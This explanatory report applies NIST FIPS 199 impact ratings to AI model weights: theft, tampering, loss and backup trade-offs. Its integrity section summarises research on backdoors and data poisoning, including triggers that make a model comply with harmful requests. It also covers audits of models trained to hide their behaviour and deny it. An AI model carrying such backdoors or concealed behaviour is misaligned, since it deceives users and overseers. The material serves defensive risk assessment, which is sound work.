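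The base model comes from the first long phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The safety-trained model, which customers use, has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A base model is harder to use, but it has no trained refusals to remove.

The versions of a model before and after safety training should normally start at the same confidentiality level, because a thief can often undo the refusals and impact ratings generally don't count safeguards. Some developers also keep a version for testing that follows instructions but has little or no training to refuse. This version is the most convenient for a thief who wants to do harm, so it needs to be listed separately.

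Checkpoints are copies of the weights that training software saves at intervals, mainly to resume a run after a hardware failure. Early ones are nearly useless, while the last ones are almost as good as the finished model. Rating each one separately would be impractical if a run produces hundreds. The developer could give every checkpoint the level it expects for the finished model, which is simple and cautious. It could instead test the model during training and apply the higher level once its abilities become a concern, which saves money but depends on good tests. Late checkpoints are easy to forget once training ends, though they may still be worth nearly as much to a thief as the final weights.

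Compressed copies store each weight with less precision. At half a byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up half a terabyte instead of a full one, often with only a modest loss of quality. The smaller copy is quicker to steal and runs on cheaper hardware, so slightly worse answers don't justify a lower impact level. But a smaller model that a developer trains to imitate a larger one is a new model with its own abilities, and it needs its own assessment.

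Weights may also be split across many files, and a modified model may exist only as a small file of changes to another model. Stine and colleagues point out that information that is not very sensitive on its own can be highly sensitive in aggregate. One file out of a hundred may be useless to a thief who can't get the rest. But a thief who steals a file of changes to an open-weight model can download the missing part. The level should therefore depend on what someone could realistically put together.

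Published weights need a separate entry because confidentiality no longer applies to them. Stine and colleagues note that an organization can maintain integrity and availability only for copies on systems it controls. A developer can't stop a stranger from altering a downloaded copy, but it still has to protect the master copy. If a developer plans to release a model, the confidentiality level applies until the day of release. Stine and colleagues note that many information types change this way over their life cycle, such as budget details that become public after a decision. The record should include the planned release date, and the developer should keep the original level if the release is delayed.

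### The unfinished revision of the catalog

NIST has been revising SP 800-60, but the revision doesn't yet help with model weights. For the January 2024 working draft, NIST built a new list of information types from only two sources, a 2013 version of the Business Reference Model and the government's registry of controlled unclassified information. The Business Reference Model divides government work into ten mission sectors, then into business functions and services. It still sorts information by activity, and it predates today's language models by years.

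The registry could offer somewhat closer matches because it includes proprietary business information and export-controlled information. But most privately developed weights fall outside that program, so a rater would still have to argue by analogy.

NIST planned to publish provisional levels for the new types later, along with a mapping from the 2008 types. The draft outline includes a task in which the rater either adjusts a provisional level or assigns a preliminary one, so agencies could apparently still rate types that are not in the catalog.

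Comments on the draft closed on March 18, 2024. In mid-November 2026, NIST's document history for the revision still listed only that draft. NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026), slides from an April 15 meeting, lists the catalog as a "released dataset" but gives it the revision number of the 2008 edition, so this seems to be the old catalog in a new format. A NIST briefing the same month described a new edition of the volume as still to come. An entry for model weights in that edition would give agencies a common starting level, which they can't get by each defining their own type.

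## Rating confidentiality: what a theft or leak of the weights could cause

Once a rater has defined an information type such as "unpublished frontier model weights", the confidentiality rating depends mostly on how a malicious adversary could use the disclosed information to do harm, which is the first question Stine and colleagues suggest. Because the question is about someone hostile who already has the information, a rater can't justify a lower level by arguing that the thief might only want to study the model.

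The rater has to decide whose harm counts and how much harm a hostile person could realistically do with the weights. No official rating of model weights appears to exist, so the rater has to infer the answers from NIST's wording and the evidence on misuse.

### Whose harm counts

A narrow reading of FIPS 199 would exclude harm to most of the public. FIPS 199 bases its categories on the potential impact "on an organization" that needs its information to carry out its mission, protect its assets, meet its legal responsibilities, maintain its daily functions and protect individuals. On this reading, "individuals" means people the organization already has some responsibility for, such as its staff, its customers and the people named in its files. If someone used a stolen model to make a weapon that killed a stranger, the death wouldn't affect the rating.

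The definitions of the impact levels fit a broader reading better. They refer to "organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals", so only the operations and assets have to be the organization's own. Stine and colleagues' question likewise puts "agency" before operations and assets but not before individuals. NIST's reference to the overall national interest would also mean very little if harm to the public didn't count.

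The glossary in SP 800-60 seems to narrow the word "individual" again, defining it as a US citizen or a foreigner with permanent residence. Taken literally, this would exclude the deaths of other foreigners, both abroad and in the United States as tourists or students. But the definition comes from privacy law. SP 800-60 uses it when discussing personal information, and the glossary entry adds that agencies may extend Privacy Act protections to other people. The definition makes much more sense for deciding whose records the government has to protect than for deciding whose deaths matter. FIPS 199's own glossary doesn't define "individual". The question would rarely change a rating anyway, because the rater would have to believe that a stolen model could kill only people outside the definition.

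SP 800-53 goes further than FIPS 199. Its control RA-2 requires organizations to categorize their systems, and in its discussion of the control, NIST tells them to consider "potential adverse impacts to other organizations" and, in accordance with the USA PATRIOT Act and Homeland Security Presidential Directives, "potential national-level adverse impacts". RA-2 isn't among the changes NIST listed for the August 2025 release, so this wording is current.

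The passage has limited force, however, because the sentence about other organizations and the nation is in the explanatory text that follows the control. The control itself requires an organization to categorize the system and its information, document the result and the reasons in the security plan, and verify that the authorizing official or a representative has approved the decision. A skeptical rater could also argue that the laws and directives the sentence cites concern matters such as terrorism and critical infrastructure, not every kind of harm to the country. That objection makes little difference for stolen model weights, because terrorism and attacks on infrastructure are the main things people worry about.

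In 2008 Stine and colleagues quoted an earlier version of RA-2 that already mentioned national-level impacts. They also asked for especially close attention to any system that affects the security of critical infrastructure, and gave "facilitation of a terrorist attack" as an example of the harm. A terrorist attack on a pipeline or a port usually damages property that the agency doesn't own, so the agency has to consider more than its own losses.

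If a rater ignores harm to individuals, other organizations and the nation, it will come up again at the next stage, because NIST's discussion of RA-3, the control for risk assessment, covers it. But by then the organization has already used the rating to choose its starting set of controls, and someone would have to argue for adding more.

Under RA-2, NIST wants senior officials, business owners and information owners to take part in categorization, as well as security staff. For model weights, the group should also include the people who test the model for dangerous abilities, because a security officer alone can't judge what a thief could do with it.

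A developer that adopts FIPS 199 voluntarily and counts only its own losses leaves out a mandatory part of the definitions, so it shouldn't claim that its rating follows the standard.

### The developer's own loss

Even so, it is useful for a developer to start by rating confidentiality only on how a theft would harm the company.

A theft would probably have at most a moderate effect on the developer's mission, because the developer would still have the original weights and could keep serving customers. The effect would be high only if the developer could no longer perform a primary function. A government order issued in response to the theft could conceivably cause that. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for every customer to comply with a directive about foreign access. But that directive didn't follow a theft, and a single episode is weak support for a rating.

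The financial effect depends heavily on what the thief does with the weights. An intelligence service that keeps the model secret and uses it internally would cost the developer few sales. An employee who posts the files on the internet could cost the developer far more, because companies beyond the reach of US courts could sell access to the same model for little more than the cost of the hardware. Since the rater has to consider a malicious adversary, the public leak is the more relevant case.

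Suppose, for illustration, that a company earns $10 billion a year, that 60 percent of this comes from one model, and that the company expects to replace the model in six months. If a leak costs it a third of that model's sales until then, the loss is:

$10 billion × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = $1 billion

A loss of a tenth of annual revenue could reasonably count as major, which would make the rating high. If a conglomerate with $300 billion in revenue owned the same model, the loss would be about 0.3 percent of revenue, and few people would call it major. The conglomerate would therefore get a lower rating for identical weights, even though a thief would gain the same thing from either company.

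An agency whose licensed copy of a closed model was stolen or leaked would lose no sales, but it could face a legal claim from the developer, and its relations with suppliers would suffer. The developer would lose much more, but its loss would count only as harm to another organization. Even the commercial damage therefore depends partly on the broader reading, which includes such harm.

Any personal records that leak with the weights add to the harm. Stine and colleagues list blackmail, identity theft and emotional distress among the harms such leaks can do to individuals, and suggest that the confidentiality level should generally be moderate.

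Counting only the owner's losses therefore gives a rating of at least moderate, which is also the minimum under the trade secret rule. For a company that depends on one closed model, the financial loss raises the rating to high. That loss is a poor basis for a high rating, because the company could diversify or launch a successor and then justify a lower one, even if the weights had become no less dangerous to anyone else.

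### Harm to other people

When harm to the public is counted, the most important test is harm to individuals, which is rated high if it involves loss of life or serious life-threatening injury. The main evidence comes from capability evaluations, which developers run to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems.

In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 9, 2026), Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, although it called this judgment much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic also thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it would add a lot to what they could do without it.

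In June, Anthropic said only that it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which a company might do as a precaution. By September it was slightly more definite about the successor, Mythos 5.1, and judged that it has them. Anthropic explained CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, which requires a model to functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons.

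These are a company's judgments about its own product. Anthropic has reasons to understate the danger, since reaching a higher threshold could bring more restrictions on a release, and perhaps some reason to exaggerate it, since a dangerous model also sounds impressive. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, encouraged the company to develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties, do more human-run tests and conduct independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated CB-2 test was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic had introduced with an earlier model in May.

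The disagreement about CB-2 doesn't affect the FIPS 199 rating much. Known chemical and biological weapons can kill people, so a model that meaningfully helps someone make one meets the test for high. If it could also help invent a new one, the harm could be worse, but the rating would still be high. The CB-1 part of the assessment is also somewhat more credible because it went against the company's interest.

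The evidence on computer attacks supports the same conclusion but fits the test for harm to individuals less well. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. In tests of skills such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), it scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 and modestly above Claude Mythos Preview. An attack on a hospital or a water system could kill people, but tests like these measure skill at breaking software, and the most predictable result of that skill is damage to other companies' systems and finances. A rater can count that damage because of RA-2 and the national interest, and it could well be major.

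Stolen weights could also help a rival build its own frontier models. Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards against this use because it was concerned about speeding up developers whose models pose similar risks but may have weaker protections. It was unsure how severe the risk is, and it judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research. A rater could mention this risk under the national interest, but it is too indirect to justify a high rating alone.

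| Harm after a theft | Who suffers it | Basis for counting it | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales and exclusivity | The developer | Finances and assets | Moderate, or high if the company depends on the model |
| Leak of personal records from training data | People in the records | Harm to individuals | Usually moderate |
| Help with a known chemical or biological weapon | The public | Harm to individuals | High |
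| Attacks on other organizations' computers | Other organizations and the public | RA-2, the national interest and, if people die, harm to individuals | Moderate or high |
| Faster progress by a less careful developer | The public | The national interest | Unclear |

Either the developer's own loss or harm to other people can therefore support a high rating. The developer's loss supports it only for some companies at some times, while harm to other people supports it for any owner of a sufficiently capable model, including an agency that has a copy and sells nothing.

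This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to every model a developer keeps private. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, one of its less capable models, would give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons. If that judgment is right, and the model's cyber abilities are also modest, its weights might deserve only a moderate rating, mainly for commercial reasons.

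### Safeguards on a hosted model

The rating has to reflect the model a thief would have, not the one customers use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same underlying weights, show how large the difference can be. Fable 5 is for general use, and separate programs called classifiers detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a different model. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic gave access only to a small number of vetted partners.

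Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run them without the classifiers and would have the abilities of Mythos 5. Fable 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers made it fall back to that model. A rater who looked only at those scores could wrongly conclude that Fable 5's weights are no more dangerous than Opus 4.8's.

The strength of the classifiers is also irrelevant to the confidentiality rating, because a thief wouldn't have to break them. Anthropic wrote that its tests suggested breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. This helps estimate what customers could do through the hosted service.

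An incident at Anthropic also shows that this kind of safeguard is separate from the model. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, which outside contractors use to rate the model's answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers could be off for these users while protecting others only because they work outside the weights.

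A model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but they should count for little in the rating because a thief can often undo them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can make a more lasting difference, and the rating could then be lower. To justify the lower rating, the developer should test what the model can do after being deliberately trained on the missing material, because a thief could train it the same way.

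This is consistent with excluding safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers, from the rating, because missing knowledge is a property of the weights themselves.

### How certain the harm has to be

A theft of the weights doesn't make an attack certain, so whether they rate high depends on how the rater interprets "could be expected to".

One interpretation is that the harm has to be the most likely result. Even the weights of Mythos 5 might not rate high under this interpretation, because most thefts would probably not lead to a death. For example, the thief might be a government that wants to use the model for translation and programming.

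Another way to rate the impact of a theft is to average the harm over all possible outcomes. Suppose that one theft in 50 led to an attack that killed 1,000 people, and the other 49 killed nobody. The average would be 20 deaths per theft, although the most likely number would be zero. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence, but they show how a small chance of a very large harm can account for most of the average.

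A rater could also base the rating on the worst realistic result. NIST's material fits this interpretation best. In FIPS 199, it says the ratings of information types give an "appropriate worst case potential impact" for the system. Stine and colleagues also include a completed record for the power plant, in which they raise the availability rating of its sensor data from low to high. They do so because a loss of availability could severely affect the plant's mission, which may then have catastrophic consequences for critical infrastructure and lead to "possible loss of human life". The deaths are only a possibility, several steps removed from the failure, but they help justify the high rating.

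Stolen weights would cause a death less directly than a power failure would, and only if someone chose to do harm with them. But Stine and colleagues' question about confidentiality already assumes a malicious adversary, which removes the main objection to counting that person's choices. The rater has to show that the model would give such a person real help. A developer's finding that a model can help people with basic training make a known weapon seems to be enough, but a general worry that AI might someday be dangerous would not be.

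The weakest point in the case for a high rating is that the text of FIPS 199 also allows rating by the most likely outcome. But that reading makes it hard to explain why the standard's example rates a power plant's sensor data high for integrity and availability.

### The case for a lower rating

#### Limited help in practice

Tests on a computer may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory, where people have to handle materials and notice mistakes. Hong and colleagues measured that help in a randomized laboratory trial, reported in February 2026, with 153 participants and AI models from mid-2025. They found no significant difference on the primary endpoint, the trial's main outcome. This is stronger evidence than a developer's opinion because random assignment produces similar groups that differ mainly in whether they have the model's help.

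The result is a good reason to doubt that the models of that time made novices much more dangerous, but it doesn't rule out an effect. If the researchers split the participants evenly, each group had 76 or 77 people. Suppose 10 percent of people would succeed without a model and 20 percent with one. At the usual standard of significance, a trial of this size would fail to detect that doubling slightly more than half the time.

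The trial also tested older models with inexperienced people, while Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned a newer model and well-resourced actors. A rater could fairly cite the trial to support a moderate rating for a model from mid-2025. For a model from late 2026, the trial mainly shows that the developer's evaluations need checking against physical experiments. A trial of the same design with a current model would be much better evidence than either the existing trial or the warning, and a clear negative result with enough participants would seriously weaken the biological case for a high rating.

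#### Capable thieves and incapable ones

One could also argue that anyone able to steal frontier weights doesn't need them. A foreign intelligence service already has biologists and hackers. A lone extremist has neither, so he would need the weights, but he can't break into a guarded data center and would struggle to run a terabyte-sized model.

This argument has some merit, but it is mostly about likelihood, which the rating leaves out. A thief can sell or post the weights, and an extremist can then rent hardware to run them or use someone else's copy. An insider who leaks the files needs no special skill at breaking in. In its June assessment, Anthropic also expected Mythos 5 without safeguards to help even well-resourced actors significantly, which contradicts the first half of the argument.

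#### Similar models that anyone can download

If an open-weight model with the same abilities will appear soon, a theft only gives the thief a head start. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and the UK government's AI Security Institute have both estimated that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by months.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The extra harm from a theft is approximately:

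extra chance of a fatal attack = (monthly chance with the model − monthly chance without it) × months until an equal model is public

Suppose the stolen model raises the monthly chance from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent. The theft then adds about 1.2 percentage points to the total chance if the lag is six months, and about 7 if it is three years. The shorter lag reduces the expected harm to a sixth, but the harm is still death, and the FIPS 199 test depends on the kind of harm to individuals, not on the number of people or the length of the danger.

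A short lag before an equally capable open-weight model appears also doesn't justify relaxing protection early, because the closed weights need protection most during those months. Similarly, economic projections, one of Stine and colleagues' examples, lose their sensitivity after publication but need protection until then.

If stolen weights are used for computer attacks, most of the danger may come from the thief having the model early. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 first to partners who defend important software. A thief with the same model could look for the same flaws while those partners were still fixing them, but six months later many of the flaws might be gone.

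Estimates of the general lag don't show when a particular dangerous ability will become public. An open-weight model might match a closed one at mathematics and programming but be worse at biology, for instance because its developer left certain data out. A rater who wants to lower the level should compare the two models on the abilities that justified the high rating.

#### Loss of sensitivity with age

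Models become less sensitive over time, and the standard allows for this. Stine and colleagues describe contract information that is rated moderate for confidentiality while the contract runs and may be rated low when it ends. A model's rating could fall in the same way once better models are available to everyone.

But the owner has to show that the change has happened. The rating applies to a theft today, and the thief can use the files for years, train them further and connect them to better tools. An old model can therefore be more useful than when its developer tested it. The owner should compare it with what the public can already use, including those same tools.

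Stine and colleagues recommend a review at least every three years, which is much too slow for an asset that might lose most of its special value in months. A developer could instead review the rating whenever an open-weight model matches its own on the relevant tests. It should also review the rating when new tests show its model is more dangerous than it had thought. If the rating is lowered, it would normally stay at moderate as long as the weights remain a trade secret.

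#### The resulting level

None of these arguments is strong enough to lower the rating for a closed model comparable to Mythos 5, as long as its developer's findings hold up and the public has nothing similar. The category so far is:

SC unpublished frontier model weights = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, x), (availability, y)}

A rater could justify the confidentiality level in the record by writing, "Disclosure would permanently give an adversary a model that, without its hosted safeguards, can help people with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Loss of life is a realistic consequence. This rating should be reviewed when a public model has comparable abilities." The rater should attach the evaluations and name the version tested so a later reviewer can check whether the reason still applies.

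### Published weights

Published weights rate "not applicable" for confidentiality because the owner has already released them to everyone, so there is no unauthorized disclosure left to prevent. If a closed model and an open one were equally capable of helping someone make a weapon, the closed one would rate high and the open one "not applicable." That rating means only that secrecy can no longer prevent the harm, not that the model is harmless. FIPS 199 has no test for the decision that mattered, which was whether to publish the weights.

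A developer therefore can't use the rating of a published model as a precedent for a closed one. If the developer publishes only the safety-trained version and keeps the base model private, the base model needs its own rating. That rating might be modest if the two versions can do almost the same harm.

The "not applicable" rating doesn't strictly fit stolen weights that someone posts online, because the owner never authorized the disclosure. But if thousands of people already have copies, another theft would add very little harm, and a low confidentiality rating might be reasonable. If instead only one foreign government has a stolen copy, another theft could still give many more people access to the model, so the high rating should stay.

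## Rating integrity and availability: tampering with the weights and losing them

Stolen weights are worth about the same to a thief no matter who owned them, so the confidentiality rating depends mostly on the model. The harm from altered or missing weights depends much more on who was relying on them. The same open-weight model could rate low for integrity and availability in an office that uses it to tidy up meeting notes, and high for both in a power plant's control room.

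### What counts as tampering

Unauthorized modification of weights can take several forms:

- Someone replaces the files with those of another model, such as an older version or one prepared in advance.
- Someone trains the model further to add a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The rest of the time the model acts normally.
- Someone trains away the model's refusals, so that the copy customers use starts helping with dangerous requests.
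- An attacker or a faulty disk damages a checkpoint, and the developer resumes training from it.

Damage to a checkpoint is often the easiest kind to notice, because a badly corrupted model produces nonsense. The developer then goes back to an earlier checkpoint and loses the computing done since. If a run costs $500 million and takes 100 days, losing one day costs about $5 million, which a frontier developer could absorb.

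Subtler changes are worse because nobody can look through a trillion numbers and find the wrong ones, the way a clerk can check a payroll record against a contract. Stine and colleagues warn that undetected loss of integrity can be catastrophic for many information types. They add that the most serious effects usually come when someone acts on the modified information or passes it on to other organizations or the public. Altered weights harm nobody while they sit in storage, but once a popular model runs on them, its answers reach a very large number of people. Stine and colleagues also note that an attacker with write access can use an agency's system as a proxy to attack others, which is a realistic danger with a model that writes software or operates computers.

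Microsoft (2026) argued in February that language models need integrity protection from development through deployment. It warned that ordinary failures in the process that builds a model, as well as malicious tampering, could produce behavior that looks normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions.

### How little data a backdoor needs

An attacker who can write to the weights can train them further. Someone without that access might still insert a backdoor through the training data, much of which developers collect from the public web. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

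Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents trained the model to write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

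One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger means the text is visibly damaged, and in the backdoored models perplexity rose by more than 200.

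Gibberish is fairly harmless, and in practice it would disrupt the service more than mislead anyone. A second experiment was closer to what a rater should worry about. Souly and colleagues further trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

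These results don't show that an outsider could put a working backdoor into a finished frontier model. The largest model in the study was far smaller than a frontier model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first phase of training survives realistic safety training afterward, and they found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They also tested only simple behaviors. But given their results, we can no longer assume that a large enough training set will dilute poisoned data enough to prevent a backdoor.

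Poisoned data may not count as tampering with the weights. Someone who posts a misleading web page hasn't touched the developer's files, and the developer runs the training itself, so a rater could reasonably say that nobody modified the weights without authorization. The cleaner solution is to list the training data as its own information type and give it the same integrity level as the weights trained on it. Stine and colleagues describe a similar case, in which air traffic control relies on weather information that isn't very sensitive by itself.

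### How well auditors find hidden behavior

Microsoft's February research included a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models by trying to extract the poisoned examples a model has memorized and work out the trigger from them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, though 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5.5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

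The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The method gives no formal guarantee, and it may miss a trigger that depends on context, such as a topic or a type of user.

Hidden behavior without a fixed trigger is harder to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviors and training it not to admit to the behavior. One version subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at what was wrong with it. It did this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

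Using only ordinary chat, the agent had a correct guess among its ten in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behavior into the model. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Tools that examine the model's internals did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

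A real auditor could do better or worse than this. The agent knew that every model had something to find, which is a large advantage, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that behavior added by narrow training may be easier to find than behavior that emerges more diffusely. But the agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and they think more work on the tools would improve the results.

A developer can detect some kinds of tampering much more simply by recording a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and checking the file against it before each use. This reliably catches replaced or edited files unless the attacker can also change the recorded hash. It doesn't catch a backdoor introduced during training, because the developer would record the hash after the backdoor was already there.

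Strictly speaking, scanners and fingerprints are safeguards, so they shouldn't lower the integrity rating. The experiments matter to the rating because they make it realistic to assume that people would use a tampered model for some time before anyone noticed.

### The integrity level

The integrity level depends on what people or machines do with the model's output.

| Use of the model | What a hidden change could cause | Defensible integrity level |
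|---|---|---|
| Summarizing routine notes | Wasted time and minor errors | Low |
| Answering questions about public services | Wrong advice to many people, lost benefits and lost public confidence | Moderate |
| Writing software or operating computers | Weaknesses in systems that the agency and others depend on | Moderate, or high if those systems protect lives |
| Controlling infrastructure or supporting defense operations | Wrong actions that could kill people | High |

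The last row has a close precedent in the completed record for the power plant, where Stine and colleagues raise the integrity level of the energy data from low to high because an adversary's changes could lead to incorrect control actions. NIST rates the plant's sensor data "not applicable" for confidentiality but high for integrity. An open-weight model in the same role would have the same pattern. For defense, the table applies only to systems that are not national security systems.

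Human review makes the middle rows harder to rate. If an employee reads every answer before anyone acts on it, the harm from a bad answer should be smaller. A rater could count this review as part of how the agency uses the model or exclude it as a safeguard.

Review shouldn't lower the impact level much in either case, because reviewers would see nothing unusual from a backdoor with a rare trigger until the trigger appears.

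A developer's master copy needs its own rating, because every customer's copy or answer comes from it. A change to it affects every use, from the trivial to the most sensitive, so the master copy should get the highest level that any known use would justify. For a closed frontier model sold for general use, that level is high.

Tampering that removes a model's refusals supports the same level. If the confidentiality rating is high because the model could help someone make a weapon, a hosted copy without refusals could give the same help. The expected harm is smaller than from theft, because the developer can withdraw a tampered model but can't recall a stolen one. However, a single death is enough for a high rating, and it could happen before the developer withdraws the model.

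The master copy's level could fall to moderate if the model had no dangerous abilities and the developer knew nobody used it where an error could kill. An agency's own copy could rate lower than the developer's, because a change to it affects only that agency's work.

### Outages and permanent loss

Availability covers both service outages, in which the servers or the network fail but the weights are not lost, and permanent loss, in which no usable copy of the weights remains.

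According to Stine and colleagues, the availability level for many information types depends on how long the disruption lasts, and a short one usually does limited harm. The illustrative company from the confidentiality rating earns $10 billion a year, 60 percent of it from one model. A full day's outage of that model would cost the company at most about $16 million in sales, or 0.16 percent of annual revenue. By that measure the impact is low, and an outage would have to last weeks to reach moderate or high.

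Time-critical uses are the exception, because serious harm can happen before anyone restores the service. If a model helps an emergency center decide where to send ambulances, an hour's outage may be too long. Stine and colleagues ask the rater to record that the information is time-critical and why. They also suggest comparing the rating with the organization's business impact analysis, which sets out how quickly each system must be restored. A low availability rating should be rechecked if the recovery target is only three hours.

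Permanently losing the weights is closer to losing the databases that Stine and colleagues use as examples, such as payroll and tax records. Permanent loss of those databases would be catastrophic for almost any agency because they are slow and expensive to rebuild. For large systems, Stine and colleagues say a catastrophic loss may justify a high availability level, depending on factors such as the system's cost and criticality.

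Deliberate deletion of the weights counts under both integrity and availability, so anyone who rates availability high because of deletion has to rate integrity high too.

### What a replacement would cost

An agency that loses an open-weight model can usually download it again, and one that licenses a closed model can ask the developer for another copy. Replacement cost therefore matters mainly to the developer.

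*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs were also a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai.

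A developer that lost its weights would mostly have to repeat the final training run, which is the cheaper part of developing a model. This assumes the training data, the code and the notes on what worked have survived. If an attacker wiped those too, replacing the weights could cost several times more.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It had earlier projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's database, shows that the record training cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4.

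Whether half a billion dollars is a major loss depends on the company. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Losing a training run that cost as much as Grok 4's would be a loss of about 5 percent of that. The same loss would ruin a company the size of MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research computing in a year.

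The delay could easily cost more than the computing. If the illustrative company needed three months to retrain its main model and had nothing to sell in its place, it would lose $1.5 billion in sales on top of the $500 million spent on the run. The $2 billion total is a fifth of its annual revenue, which most people would call major. But the company could keep some customers by offering an older model.

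### The availability level

Impact ratings generally ignore backups, but when judging whether a total loss is realistic, a rater can fairly count the copies of a model that is in use. The developer needs those copies on many servers to answer customers, so they are part of normal operations rather than a precaution.

This supports a moderate level for a widely deployed model at a large developer. The same developer could justify a high level for a model that has just finished training and exists only on the training cluster, especially if the company is relying on it for next year's revenue. The level could drop once the model is in service. A time-critical use that protects lives would raise it to high again, whatever the cost of retraining.

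The availability level for an agency's copy depends almost entirely on the work the model supports. Low is reasonable if staff can do that work without the model for a few days and obtain another copy. Stine and colleagues also warn about undetected loss of availability, which applies to archives. If nobody tests an archived copy, its owner may not learn that it is unreadable until the other copies are lost.

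### The conflict over backup copies

The obvious protection against losing the weights is to keep more copies, but each one is another thing to steal. Suppose that in a given year each copy has a chance q of being destroyed and a chance p of being stolen, and that these events are independent. With n copies:

P(all copies lost) = qⁿ

P(at least one copy stolen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being lost and a 1 percent chance of being stolen, adding a second copy cuts the risk of total loss to 0.01 percent and raises the risk of theft to about 2 percent. A third copy raises the risk of theft to about 3 percent with little further benefit, because the risk of total loss was already so small.

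An intruder with an administrator's password could delete every copy of the weights on the network, so three connected copies may protect the developer little better than one. A single offline copy in another building does much more for availability because a remote attacker can't easily reach it. That copy adds little to the risk of theft if the model already runs on thousands of servers, but it could account for a large part of that risk if the model is unreleased and held on one guarded cluster.

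Encryption reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If the developer stores an encrypted backup separately from its key, a thief who takes only the backup can't use it. But losing the key also makes the backup useless to the developer.

Backups help integrity only if the copies themselves have not been tampered with. If a developer copies its current weights every night and someone alters them unnoticed, the archive will soon fill with the altered version. A copy made at the end of training that nobody can overwrite, stored with its cryptographic hash, lets the developer check the current weights for changes and restore the originals.

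FIPS 199 has no rule for trading one objective against another. Losing the weights mostly harms the developer, which can recover by spending money, while a theft of dangerous weights is permanent and mostly harms other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to keep more copies than the public would want. For a closed model rated high for confidentiality and moderate for availability, one or two encrypted offline copies are easier to defend than a dozen convenient ones.

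## Combining the ratings into a system category: a worked example

Security controls apply to whole computer systems, and a system that holds frontier weights usually holds other information too. In step 4 of SP 800-60, the organization combines the ratings of all the information on a system into one category for the system.

Stine and colleagues put the work in this order. The raters look at all the information types together and take the highest level for each objective, which is the high water mark. They raise a level if the circumstances of the system call for it. Then they take the highest of the three levels as the system's overall impact level and record their reasons. The arithmetic is short:

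system confidentiality = max(low, confidentiality of type 1, …, confidentiality of type n)

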